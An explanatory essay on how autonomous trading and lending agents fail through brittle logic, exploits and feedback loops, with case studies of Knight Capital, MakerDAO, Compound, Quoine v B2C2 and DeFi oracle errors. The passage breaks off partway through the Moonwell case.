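# How autonomous economic agents fail: brittle logic, exploits at machine speed and runaway feedback loops

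## What autonomous economic agents are and how their markets work

An autonomous economic agent is a program with authority to trade, lend, price or pay without a person approving each action. Banks and trading firms have run such programs on stock exchanges for decades. Others manage loans on blockchains or adjust prices in online shops. More recently, some have begun to buy and sell shares for private customers under the direction of a large language model (LLM). Most of the time these agents do roughly what their owners want. They tend to fail in one of three ways: the agent applies a rule to a case its designers did not foresee, somebody exploits a flaw to take money, or an error sets off reactions that make it larger.

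A program is an autonomous economic agent if it has the authority to act unprompted, however simple it is, so a ten-line script that can sell shares on its own qualifies while a brilliant model that only writes recommendations does not. Changing a single setting can turn a program into an agent. By default, customers must approve each trade made by the trading agents that the American retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced in September. A customer who switches off this approval turns an assistant into an autonomous economic agent without changing the underlying model.

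### From a fixed rule to a language model with a wallet

The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as "sell if the price falls to $90". A person wrote the rule, anyone with access can read it, and the same input always produces the same output.

A learned trading policy is harder to inspect. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning. A program trades in past or simulated markets, receives a score for the results (usually profit minus a penalty for risk) and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. This produces a function from market conditions to actions that nobody wrote, and its behavior is hard to predict in conditions the training never covered.

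An LLM agent takes instructions in ordinary language. The model reads prices, news and account data, picks a tool, receives the result and picks the next step. The tool might be a brokerage account or a wallet, which is software that holds the keys to funds on a blockchain. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) contrasts these agents with conventional trading algorithms by their capacity to adapt and to use context from text. The designs it studies divide the work among model-driven analyst, researcher, manager and trader roles. However, *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) points out that an LLM's output can vary from run to run on identical input, because the model samples its words at random. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave later than it would be for a fixed rule.

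Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, divides this history into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance) and argues that they differ mainly in how much of the work they automate, and less in how sophisticated the model is. Early systems automated one rule or one forecast, while agentic systems can do everything from gathering information to placing the order. This distinction also seems useful for understanding failure, since each extra step is another place where a mistake can occur. Gong expects most agents in the near term to work under supervision, within human decision processes.

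Algithami's survey of 317 works distinguishes five ways agents access blockchains: read-only analysis, simulating and drafting transactions, delegated execution, autonomous signing, and multi-agent workflows. In the first two, someone else takes the final action. Autonomy, as used here, begins with delegated execution, where the agent can act within permissions its owner granted beforehand.

### Order books, leverage and liquidation

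Many exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), sorted by price. Suppose the bids for a stock are for 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.90 and 300 at $9.70. Somebody who sells 500 shares at once uses up the first two bids and most of the third, receives an average of $9.84 per share, and leaves the best bid at $9.70. The price change that an order causes is its price impact. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and this book has little of it.

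Market makers supply much of the liquidity in most markets. These firms, now largely run by software, post a bid and an ask at the same time and earn the gap between them. Many are free to widen that gap or withdraw their offers when prices start to jump, so liquidity measured in a calm market can be a poor guide to liquidity in a panic.

Leverage means trading with borrowed money. Take a trader who has $1,000, borrows $4,000 and buys 50 tokens at $100 each. The tokens are collateral, which the lender can sell if the loan becomes unsafe. Suppose the lender requires the trader's own share to stay at or above 10% of the position's value. At a price P the position is worth 50P and the trader's share is 50P − 4,000, so the trader breaches the requirement when

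50P − 4,000 < 0.10 × 50P, which gives P < $88.89.

A fall of about 11% is enough to make the lender's software sell the tokens, a forced sale called a liquidation. By then the trader has lost $556 of the original $1,000. The 10% margin gives the lender time to sell before the price falls below $80, where the tokens no longer cover the debt. But if the price drops straight from $95 to $78, the sale raises $3,900 against a debt of $4,000, and somebody other than the trader has to absorb the missing $100. A trader who borrowed only $1,000 against the same $1,000 stake could withstand a fall of 44% under the same rule.

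A liquidation is also a sell order, with a price impact like any other. When many traders hold similar positions, one forced sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Traders call this a liquidation cascade.

### Blockchains, oracles and flash loans

A blockchain is a ledger kept as identical copies on many computers, which add to it under shared rules. A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds assets and transfers them according to fixed rules. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of lending, exchange and other financial services that run on smart contracts instead of through a bank or broker.

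Mistakes on a blockchain are expensive because a finished transaction is normally final and whoever holds an account's private key controls the money in it. A stock exchange, by contrast, can cancel trades that were plainly erroneous. Algithami compares a faulty blockchain transaction, which can lose money permanently, with a faulty request to a weather service, which gives its user wrong information.

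DeFi needs its own versions of the mechanisms above. A lending contract typically holds the borrower's collateral and, once its value drops too close to the debt, lets any outsider repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. Bots compete to do this, so the liquidators are also autonomous economic agents. Many DeFi exchanges replace the order book with a pool of two assets and a formula. In a common version, the product of the two amounts must stay constant, apart from fees, and their ratio sets the price. If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, the price is $1,000. A buyer who pays in $100,000 gets about 91 tokens and raises the price by 21% to $1,210. In a pool ten times the size, the same purchase would raise the price by about 2%.

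A smart contract cannot look up a price on an outside exchange by itself. It relies on an oracle, a service that supplies it with outside data, usually prices. If the oracle delivers a wrong price, the contract will lend or liquidate based on it unless its developers built in a check.

Blockchain transactions can also be atomic, meaning that their steps either all take effect or all fail. This makes possible flash loans, a kind of credit that ordinary banks don't offer. A borrower takes and repays a flash loan within one transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because if the borrower doesn't repay, the loan and everything the borrower did with it are canceled. Traders use flash loans for legitimate purposes such as closing a price gap between two exchanges. But the loans also let someone with very little money use millions of dollars for the length of one transaction, so a contract's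 designers can no longer assume that only the rich can place an enormous order.

Pending transactions on public blockchains are often visible before they take effect. A rival can read an agent's order in the queue and trade just ahead of it. Algithami advises treating the queue as hostile.

### Three failures and two questions

Brittle logic means rules that work in the cases their designers expected and fail badly in others. An exploit is the deliberate use of a flaw in a system's rules or code to take value from it. A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as input, and it amplifies when each round reinforces the last.

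These failures differ in whether there is an adversary and whether the error grows by itself. Brittle logic alone involves neither. The program does the wrong thing, perhaps thousands of times, but one wrong action does not cause a larger one. An exploit has an adversary, who picks the moment and the amount. An amplifying loop needs no adversary and keeps growing after its first cause has gone. A failure can also involve both an adversary and a growing error, when an attacker sets off a loop on purpose. Wang and Saxena worry about this case in particular, for instance a fake headline that starts many agents selling at once.

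A hypothetical bot shows how closely brittle logic, machine-speed exploits and runaway feedback loops are related. The bot holds a token and takes its price from one small exchange. Every minute that this price is more than 5% below the day's average, the bot sells a tenth of its original holding on that exchange. The bot's logic is flawed because it treats the latest price in one thin market as the token's real worth.

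One night the exchange's data feed breaks and reports a price of zero for ten minutes. The bot makes ten equal sales, at whatever price the few buyers awake will pay, and ends up with nothing left to sell. This is an example of brittle logic. The buyers get cheap tokens, but they aren't adversaries, because they know nothing about the bot.

Now suppose a rival has worked out the rule. The rival pushes the price on the small exchange down by 6%, buys the bot's tokens cheaply as the bot sells them, and waits for the price to recover. The rule has misfired as it did before, but this time the rival chose when, which makes it an exploit.

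In the third case, the feed works and nobody is acting maliciously. The price dips by 6% on ordinary bad news, the bot sells, and its sale lowers the price further. One bot would soon run out of tokens to sell. But if several hundred traders run copies with triggers set from 5% to 30%, each round of selling can push the price past the next group's trigger, and the total fall may be many times larger than the news justified.

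The fixes also differ. A check that rejects a price of zero would have prevented only the first loss. Comparing prices across several exchanges would make the rival's scheme much more expensive, but it would do little about the feedback loop, because the price really has fallen and the bot's data is accurate.

All three can happen at machine speed, meaning fast enough that the harm is complete before a person could notice, decide and act. An exploit inside a single atomic transaction is the extreme case, since no one can intervene between its first step and its last.

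### How far AI agents act on markets now

Automated trading is old and widespread. Gong cites research showing that it had changed liquidity, price formation and volatility within the trading day long before LLM agents arrived. These newer agents still control relatively little money.

Professional firms appear cautious about autonomous AI. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a central bankers' forum in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) found that in shopping and payments, agents so far mainly recommend and humans still execute. Breeden added that this could change quickly in trading, and raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails.

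Retail customers are moving faster. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives authorised agents access to other companies' data and services. According to The Information, such an agent can trade with a set sum in a dedicated account without a human approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, and by 29 September Robinhood put the number of customers with agentic accounts at over 150,000. That is about half a percent of the company's roughly 29 million customers, a total given in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

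The sums are smaller still. On Robinhood's earnings call in late October, available in Chinese in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. The average across 150,000 accounts was about $1,700, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. Tenev also said that use and trading were accelerating.

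Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, a figure that has been widely repeated. But Robinhood's own statement was about uses of its tools, which include market data sources, so many of those uses may only be an agent checking a price.

In its September announcement, Robinhood also said it would offer agents inside its own app, for customers who would never connect one themselves. It said it would add "Loops" too, which are standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. In October, Tenev described the in-app version as available but still early. Some agents can spend as well as trade. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Robinhood customers could give an agent a virtual credit card, with an optional monthly cap.

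The Finance Magnates trade report *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, each isolating the client funds involved. The crypto exchange Gemini (2026), unrelated to Google's model of that name, announced in April that customers could trade through Claude, ChatGPT or any other AI. Kraken, Coinbase and OKX also opened access to AI agents during the year.

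Binance followed in August with Agent OS, which lets agents trade on customers' accounts. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, an automatically written entry in an OECD monitor, classed the launch as a hazard because the platform had no built-in loss limits, but noted no actual harm so far. According to the technology site tbreak, Binance's separate wallet for agents has daily limits, including $50,000 for swapping one token for another, but trading on the exchange itself has no cap beyond the money the customer moves into the agent's sub-account. The agent reasons in whichever AI app the customer chose, so Binance can see the trades but cannot tell whether a bad one came from faulty information or from manipulation.

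## Brittle logic: rules that fail in unforeseen cases

Brittle logic is hard to spot in advance because it works most of the time. In unusual conditions, a brittle rule suddenly becomes ruinous instead of doing slightly worse, and the program keeps running at full speed because it doesn't check whether the usual conditions still hold.

Brittleness has at least four sources. Suppose a lending contract is meant to sell a borrower's collateral once it is worth less than 150% of the loan. The first source is a coding error, where the program departs from its design. The developer might mistype the comparison, so that the contract sells the collateral of safe borrowers. The second is a rule that states the wrong goal. The code may correctly follow a design that accepts the highest bid for the collateral, even though the lender needs enough money to cover the loan. The third is an assumption that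 goes out of date. The developers may have relied on bids arriving within minutes, as they did in testing, but bids take longer when the network is busy. The fourth is a missing check between parts. One component might record that a borrower has repaid while another sells the collateral anyway, because nobody connected the two.

The distinction is useful because these flaws escape different kinds of testing. Comparing the code with the design will catch a typing mistake but not a wrong goal, because the wrong goal is in both. A test passed years ago is little evidence that an assumption still holds. Testers who examine each component separately can approve them all without noticing that a connection is missing.

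### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because one of its servers ran code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

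The fault was in SMARS, a router that split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent was filled, but nobody noticed because nobody was using it.

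Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange created a program for individual investors' orders, and Knight had to adapt its router. It had little time, because the exchange's plan had won approval only a month before its launch on 1 August (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*).

Knight's engineers meant to replace Power Peg with the new code, but they reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that selects which code will handle an order. A "yes" would start the new retail function on an updated server, but Power Peg on a server with the old software. So the plan was safe only if all eight of the router's servers had the update. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. The firm had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.

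Knight had a warning on the morning of the launch. At about 8:01 an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff by the time the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without checking how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it had no way to send that information to the router. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades per customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended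 up with an unwanted $3.5 billion in stocks and had sold another $3.15 billion in stocks it did not own.

The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%. Shares in one small company, Wizzard Software, rose from $3.50 to $14.76, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

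Knight had a limit that could have contained the damage. The unexplained shares accumulated in an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost at once. But the limit was not connected to the router. It was only there for people watching a monitoring screen, which showed positions but not limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing at the open but could not quickly work out why, because it held positions from several sources. Knight also had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, and all 212 of these orders had arrived before then.

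While the router was still trading, Knight's engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This was understandable, since engineers usually suspect the newest change first. But removing it left the old code on all eight servers, so more of the incoming orders started Power Peg.

The initial estimate of the loss was $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, according to Popper (2012). Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had broken the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of connecting to exchanges. The case was the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

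The technician's missed server triggered the failure, but an outdated assumption and two missing checks made it dangerous. The firm assumed that nobody would ever run Power Peg again, and it had no check between the order records and the router or between the position limit and the router. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event, which is probably right. But a double-check guards only against botched installations, while an automatic stop limits the loss from any error in the router, including unforeseen ones.

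Knight could have learned this from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote live prices on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that one system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send unintended orders. The remedy was already in use in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically when they breached a limit on profit and loss.

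### MakerDAO's auctions, 12 March 2020

Knight's failure began inside the firm, whereas MakerDAO, a DeFi lender, got into trouble with rules that had mostly worked and that nobody had recently changed. Its borrowers lock up a token such as ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, in a "vault" as collateral for loans of Dai, a token designed to stay worth one US dollar. If the collateral's value falls below a minimum ratio to the debt, which for ether was then 150%, MakerDAO's smart contracts auction the collateral for Dai. Independent bots called keepers bid, and the highest bid wins.

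The auction is a sensible way to get a fair price as long as several keepers compete. If only one bids, the highest bid is whatever that keeper chooses to offer. The auction rule therefore relied on an unstated assumption about how many keepers would bid and how quickly they could act.

On 12 and 13 March 2020, during the market panic over the coronavirus, ether lost more than half its value in 36 hours. Traders rushed to move funds, which congested the Ethereum network and sharply raised "gas", the fee users pay to have a transaction processed. Many transactions arrived late or failed. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counted 4,447 auctions, from about 1,200 vaults, and only about four active keepers to bid in them. The keeper run by the Maker Foundation, which supported the project, had technical trouble that the congestion made worse, and it struggled to place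 bids for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two began to submit "zero bids", offers barely above zero, and won many auctions because nobody outbid them.

More keepers would have helped, but they too would have had trouble getting Dai. A keeper pays in Dai and receives ether, so it has to sell the ether for more Dai before it can bid again. On 12 March, Dai was so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126 instead of one dollar, and the exchanges where keepers might have bought it also had delays. The crash therefore kept bidders away from the thousands of auctions it had triggered. A test that varied only the price of ether, with the network running normally, would have missed this problem.

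Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimated that bidders who offered zero Dai took over $8 million of ether. Holders of MKR, MakerDAO's governance token, and vault owners bore this loss. The auctions fell about 5.4 million Dai short of covering the debts, and MakerDAO made up nearly all of the shortfall by creating and selling 20,980 new MKR, which diluted existing holders' stakes. Vault owners should have received whatever collateral remained after their debts. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) put their loss at up to $2.5 million. The shortfall and the owners' loss come to about $7.9 million, close to Glassnode's figure. Some owners lost all their collateral, and in September MakerDAO decided not to compensate them.

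The same day exposed a brittle rule in software meant to protect these owners. DeFi Saver (2020) offered a service that automatically repaid part of a customer's loan when the vault's collateral ratio dropped below a chosen level, usually 170% to 175%. It had to act before the ratio reached 150%, when MakerDAO would liquidate the vault, so it relied on the price falling gradually. But MakerDAO updated its official price in steps, and after a two-hour pause the next step was from $166 to $136. A vault at 180% before that update would be at 147% after it, without ever being in the range where the service could act. DeFi Saver calculated that this one update would carry 80 of its 280 vaults past the range, and warned its customers to intervene themselves.

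*Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) similarly found that the auction-based liquidation mechanism worked well most of the time but had difficulties under stress. Its usual performance offers limited reassurance, because a liquidation system exists mainly for times of stress.

MakerDAO's voters soon changed the auction settings to suit what the network could handle. They also gained the power to suspend auctions immediately, according to Crowdfund Insider, which described a further proposal to restart any auction with fewer than three bids or fewer than two separate bidders. Under that proposal, the code would check for competition instead of assuming it. In a forum post titled *Designing and Educating for Congestion*, written on the day of the crash, a developer suggested that designers treat congestion much like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone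 deliberately floods a system to block other users. Designers should then assume that bids will sometimes fail to arrive, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

It is still unclear whether anyone was to blame. Glassnode called the event an exploit, but MakerDAO's own review, published three weeks later, found too little evidence to support or dismiss the idea of a coordinated attack. The auction contract would have handled the zero bids the same way whether the bidders knew their rivals were stuck and exploited the flaw, or ran bots that always open with a very low bid and got lucky.

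### Compound's reward error, September 2021

At Compound, another DeFi lender, a repair introduced a new fault. Compound rewarded lenders and borrowers with its own token, COMP, and in each market both sides received the same rate. The code worked as specified, but the specification didn't serve the designers' aim of encouraging use of the system. According to the proposal to change it, published on the governance site Tally, the rewards for borrowing some assets exceeded the interest, so people were in effect earning money by taking out loans. Compound was paying for borrowing that was worthwhile only because of the rewards.

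Proposal 62 would let voters set separate rates for lenders and borrowers. Several members of the community reviewed it, and COMP holders passed it by 729,781 votes to none. It took effect on 29 September 2021. The new code contained an error. According to a comment quoted in CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss*, it used "greater than" in two places where it should have used "greater than or equal to". As a result, some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned.

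People spotted the problem within hours but could not stop it. Founder Robert Leshner wrote that there were "no admin controls or community tools" to switch off the rewards, NewsBTC's *Compound Finance suffers bug* reported. Any change to the code had to go through the same process as Proposal 62. According to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance passes proposal to fix COMP distribution bug*, that meant two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day time lock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect.

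Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explained that the delay was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the founding company out of its central role. But it rested on the assumption that the danger would come from a proposed change and that the existing code was safe to run in the meantime. After 29 September, the danger came from the existing code, which was not safe to run while a proposed change waited out the delay.

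The wait increased the losses because a reserve contract could refill the faulty one. At first the error seemed to put at most 280,000 COMP at risk, worth over $80 million, because that was all the faulty contract held. The following Sunday, when the error had been public for days, another 202,472 COMP, then worth $68 million, moved across from the reserve. Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again* reported that four users had soon taken $21.5 million.

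Proposal 63, a stopgap, would have temporarily switched off all rewards. It passed, but with 162,221 votes against. Other companies had built products that automatically claimed COMP for their customers, and those transactions would have failed. According to Tally's newsletter, some voters thought keeping these services running mattered more than the remaining money. The proposer withdrew Proposal 63 on 6 October. Proposal 64, which fixed the error without breaking the other products, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty code did.

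Press reports of the loss range from $80 million to $140 million, mostly because some count what the contract first held and others count everything that was ever at risk. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported that, as of mid-October, users had wrongly claimed and then returned 163,000 COMP, another 130,000 had never left the contract, and about 200,000 were still missing. Tally counted 190,000 missing tokens and valued them at around $60 million, which seems the best single figure for the loss. The tokens came from Compound's store of future rewards, and users' own deposits were unaffected.

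### If the code ran as written, did it fail?

Power Peg on Knight's eighth server, MakerDAO's auction contract and Compound's reward contract all carried out their instructions perfectly, so it isn't obvious what it means to call any of these programs a failure.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in *On malfunctioning software* (2014) that software itself can hardly malfunction. One screwdriver can be worse than others of the same model because its tip is worn or its handle is cracked, but copies of a program don't differ in this way. If a developer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy will add correctly. Unless the hardware breaks, the mistake is always in the design, and the designer is responsible for it. The paper allows only that a whole program can malfunction in a loose sense, when it has a harmful side effect that a comparable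 program avoids.

This fits Compound well. It fits Knight less well, because it's hard to say which design contained the mistake. Power Peg worked until 2003. Moving the counter in 2005 did no harm as long as Power Peg stayed idle, and reusing the flag in 2012 would have been harmless if all eight servers had received the update. De Haas and Houkes (2025) raise a similar objection in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, arguing that the case against malfunction assumes an engineer with complete control over a self-contained program. Real software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and its behavior depends on many other people and systems, so it can perform badly without a hardware fault or a design error. MakerDAO's auctions are an example of this dependence, because the network around them changed between 11 and 12 March while their code stayed the same.

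On either view, I think judging whether code failed requires a standard from outside the code, such as a specification, a stated purpose, or what the people involved reasonably expected. When money has changed hands, those people usually disagree about which standard applies.

One answer is that only the code counts, a position known in DeFi as "code is law". Strangers who share no bank and perhaps no court can deal with each other because the contract is public and applies the same rules to everyone. If the designers' intentions could override it, someone would have to decide what those intentions were, and users would again depend on the kind of middleman DeFi was built to remove. When Leshner pressed recipients to return their COMP, Fortune (2021) quoted a user who compared the error to sending a payment to the wrong address. Users who do that don't get their money back, so on this view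 it would be unfair to make an exception for Compound.

The opposing answer is that people agree to what they understand a contract to do. Compound's voters approved a plan to split rewards between lenders and borrowers. None of them voted to give away tens of millions of dollars, and a mistyped comparison that the reviewers also missed can hardly be called their considered will. Many recipients were apparently persuaded by this argument, or by Leshner's threats of legal action, which he soon dropped for a friendlier appeal. About 45% of the wrongly claimed tokens came back. Proposal 65, which was up for a vote in mid-October, would have recorded how much each of the others still owed, which makes sense only if the code was not the whole agreement.

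Judges have had to choose between these views in at least one case involving two trading programs, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to its own quoting program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders, and over six days the order book for ether against bitcoin thinned out. The exchange's software valued customers' leveraged positions by what it would cost to close them in that order book, so it wrongly classed two customers as unable to cover their loans. The software then began buying ether for them at any price on offer.

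These purchases used up the cheaper offers until the lowest remaining ones came from a program run by the trading firm B2C2. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the order book was too thin to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

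B2C2 won on the contract claim. Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible, and the court found no term that allowed the exchange to cancel one on its own. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 was taking advantage of their mistake. The court held that B2C2's program was deterministic and could do only what its author had told it to, so the relevant knowledge was the author's. He had wanted to keep his software running and had not thought these trades were a real possibility. The trial judge had called his programming opportunistic but not sinister.

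B2C2 won because of a sentence in ordinary English on Quoine's website, and a different sentence could have given Quoine the right to cancel, so the case only partly supports the idea that "code is law". Intent could also matter under the majority's approach. The law review article *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that the result could change if a programmer learned of the other side's mistake before the trade and let the program run on to profit from it. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Mance's test seems closer to how people would treat such a trade if they had made it face to face. The majority's test is more predictable, but it rewards programmers for not thinking about what their fallback prices might do.

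The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has since offered countries a middle course in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template for national legislation. It recognizes that contract terms can consist of computer code, but its commentary warns that the code often only carries out terms written elsewhere. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if another company runs it. That person cannot disown the action merely because it was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if the person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that the person did not expect it. Someone who claimed millions of dollars in COMP for a modest loan would struggle to argue that the second condition was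 not met. But it is unclear to whom the law would attribute the payments, since COMP holders share control of Compound's contract.

Whatever the parties have agreed overrides the exception, including exchange rules for reversing mistaken trades. Knight's case shows how narrow those rules can be. Nobody believed that Knight had intended its 4 million trades, but the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 140 stocks and canceled trades in only six. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, praised the exchanges for following clearly defined rules on which trades they could cancel, according to the law firm CMS's summary of her statement (2012). Knight bore the rest of the loss, and the people who had traded with it could rely on their trades. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, now offers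 companies standard wording for settling such questions in advance.

LLM agents will make those questions harder. The Singapore majority could ask what B2C2's programmer had in mind because he had chosen the number 10 himself. When a language model sets a price, no programmer has chosen it, and the same model might have produced a different price a minute later. UNCITRAL drafted its exception mainly for such unpredictable systems, but countries that adopt the model law may leave that article out.

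## False inputs: bad prices and fake news

An agent with sound rules can still fail if it acts on false information. For example, a lending contract may sell a borrower's collateral when the collateral no longer covers the debt. This works well when the contract has the right prices, but if its oracle reports the collateral at a thousandth of its real value, it will sell the collateral of borrowers whose loans were safe.

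Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets*, set out the test that Aave, one of the largest DeFi lenders, applies to its loans. Aave's contracts compute a "health factor",

H = (C₁ℓ₁ + C₂ℓ₂ + …) ÷ D,

where each C is the value of one kind of collateral, each ℓ is the fraction of that value Aave will count, and D is the value of the debt. Once H falls below 1, anyone can liquidate the loan. Both C and D depend on oracle prices. Take a borrower with $2,000 of collateral, of which 80% counts, and a debt of $1,000, so that H is 1.6. If the oracle wrongly halves the price of the collateral, or doubles the price of the borrowed token, H drops to 0.8 and the borrower loses collateral. If it multiplies the collateral's price by ten instead, the borrower can run up a debt of nearly $16,000 against $2,000 of real collateral and never come back. Errors that lower H hurt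 borrowers, and errors that raise it hurt lenders.

A wrong input can be mistaken, manipulated or unrepresentative. A mistaken price comes from an error, such as a missing term in a formula, and may not match any price anyone ever paid. A manipulated price is one that somebody has distorted to profit from the agent's response. An unrepresentative price comes from real trades, but in a small or disturbed market, so it is a poor guide to what the asset would fetch elsewhere. It is hard for a program to reject because the data contains no error. The price data alone may not show whether a strange price was accidental or deliberate.

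### How an oracle forms a price

Most price oracles collect prices from exchanges, combine them into one figure, check it against a limit and send it to the blockchain in a signed message. The lending contract then treats the latest accepted price as correct. A cheaper design reads the price directly from a single DeFi pool, whose price anyone with a flash loan may be able to distort.

Averaging a token's price over time protects against brief distortions. If a token trades at $1.00 for 59 minutes and at $1.30 for one, its hourly average is $1.005. To move the average much further, someone has to hold the price up for longer while other traders sell at that price. But the average is just as slow to reflect real changes. Ten minutes after a token loses 30% of its value, the hourly average is down only 5%, and a lender relying on it is still making loans against collateral overvalued by more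 than a third. OpenZeppelin (2020), a security firm that audited a price oracle for Compound, noted that longer averaging periods make manipulation harder and more expensive but may make the prices less current.

Taking the median of several sources protects against a fault in any one of them. With five exchanges, two can report wrong prices without pushing the median outside the range of the other three. The median also adds delay. OpenZeppelin warned that after a sudden jump, a median shows the new price only once half the sources have reported it, and that a congested network makes the wait longer. Networks tend to be congested when prices are moving fastest, as MakerDAO found in March 2020. The sources also have to be independent, but a little-known token may trade in only one or two places.

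A sanity bound rejects any price outside a set range. It is easy to add and catches absurd prices, but it can also reject a correct price that is surprising. The MakerDAO update that lowered ether's price from $166 to $136, a fall of 18%, reflected a real market collapse. An oracle that rejected any move above 15% would have kept the price at $166.

The bound itself can also be wrong. Aave accepts wstETH, a token that represents ether locked up to help run the Ethereum network. The locked ether earns rewards, so each wstETH is worth a slowly growing amount of ether. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Aave fixes stETH oracle bug that triggered 700k in liquidations* (2026), Aave's oracle capped the growth of this exchange rate to protect against manipulation. It calculated the cap from a stored rate and date. On 10 March 2026, a newly installed program updated both for the first time. It supplied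 a recent date, but the contract let the stored rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so the rate stayed too low for its new date.

As a result, the oracle undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026). That was enough to push a loan backed only by wstETH below the liquidation line if its health factor had been under about 1.03. Bots liquidated roughly $26.6 million, from 34 accounts according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). The users lost much less, 345 ether or about $700,000, because a liquidation also pays off debt. Aave's risk manager promised to compensate them. LlamaRisk, another adviser to Aave, argued that testing the update on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the inconsistency. That seems right, although LlamaRisk was also asking for a bigger role in approving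 such updates.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

In February 2026, Moonwell, a lender on two smaller blockchains linked to Ethereum, got a badly wrong price although nothing unusual had happened in the market. Moonwell accepted cbETH, a token similar to wstETH, as collateral. One cbETH was then worth about 1.12 ether. An oracle has to multiply this ratio by the dollar price of ether to get a price in dollars, but an update that took effect on 15 February left out that step. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous post-mortem, says the oracle began to report cbETH at $1.12 when its market price was around $2,200.

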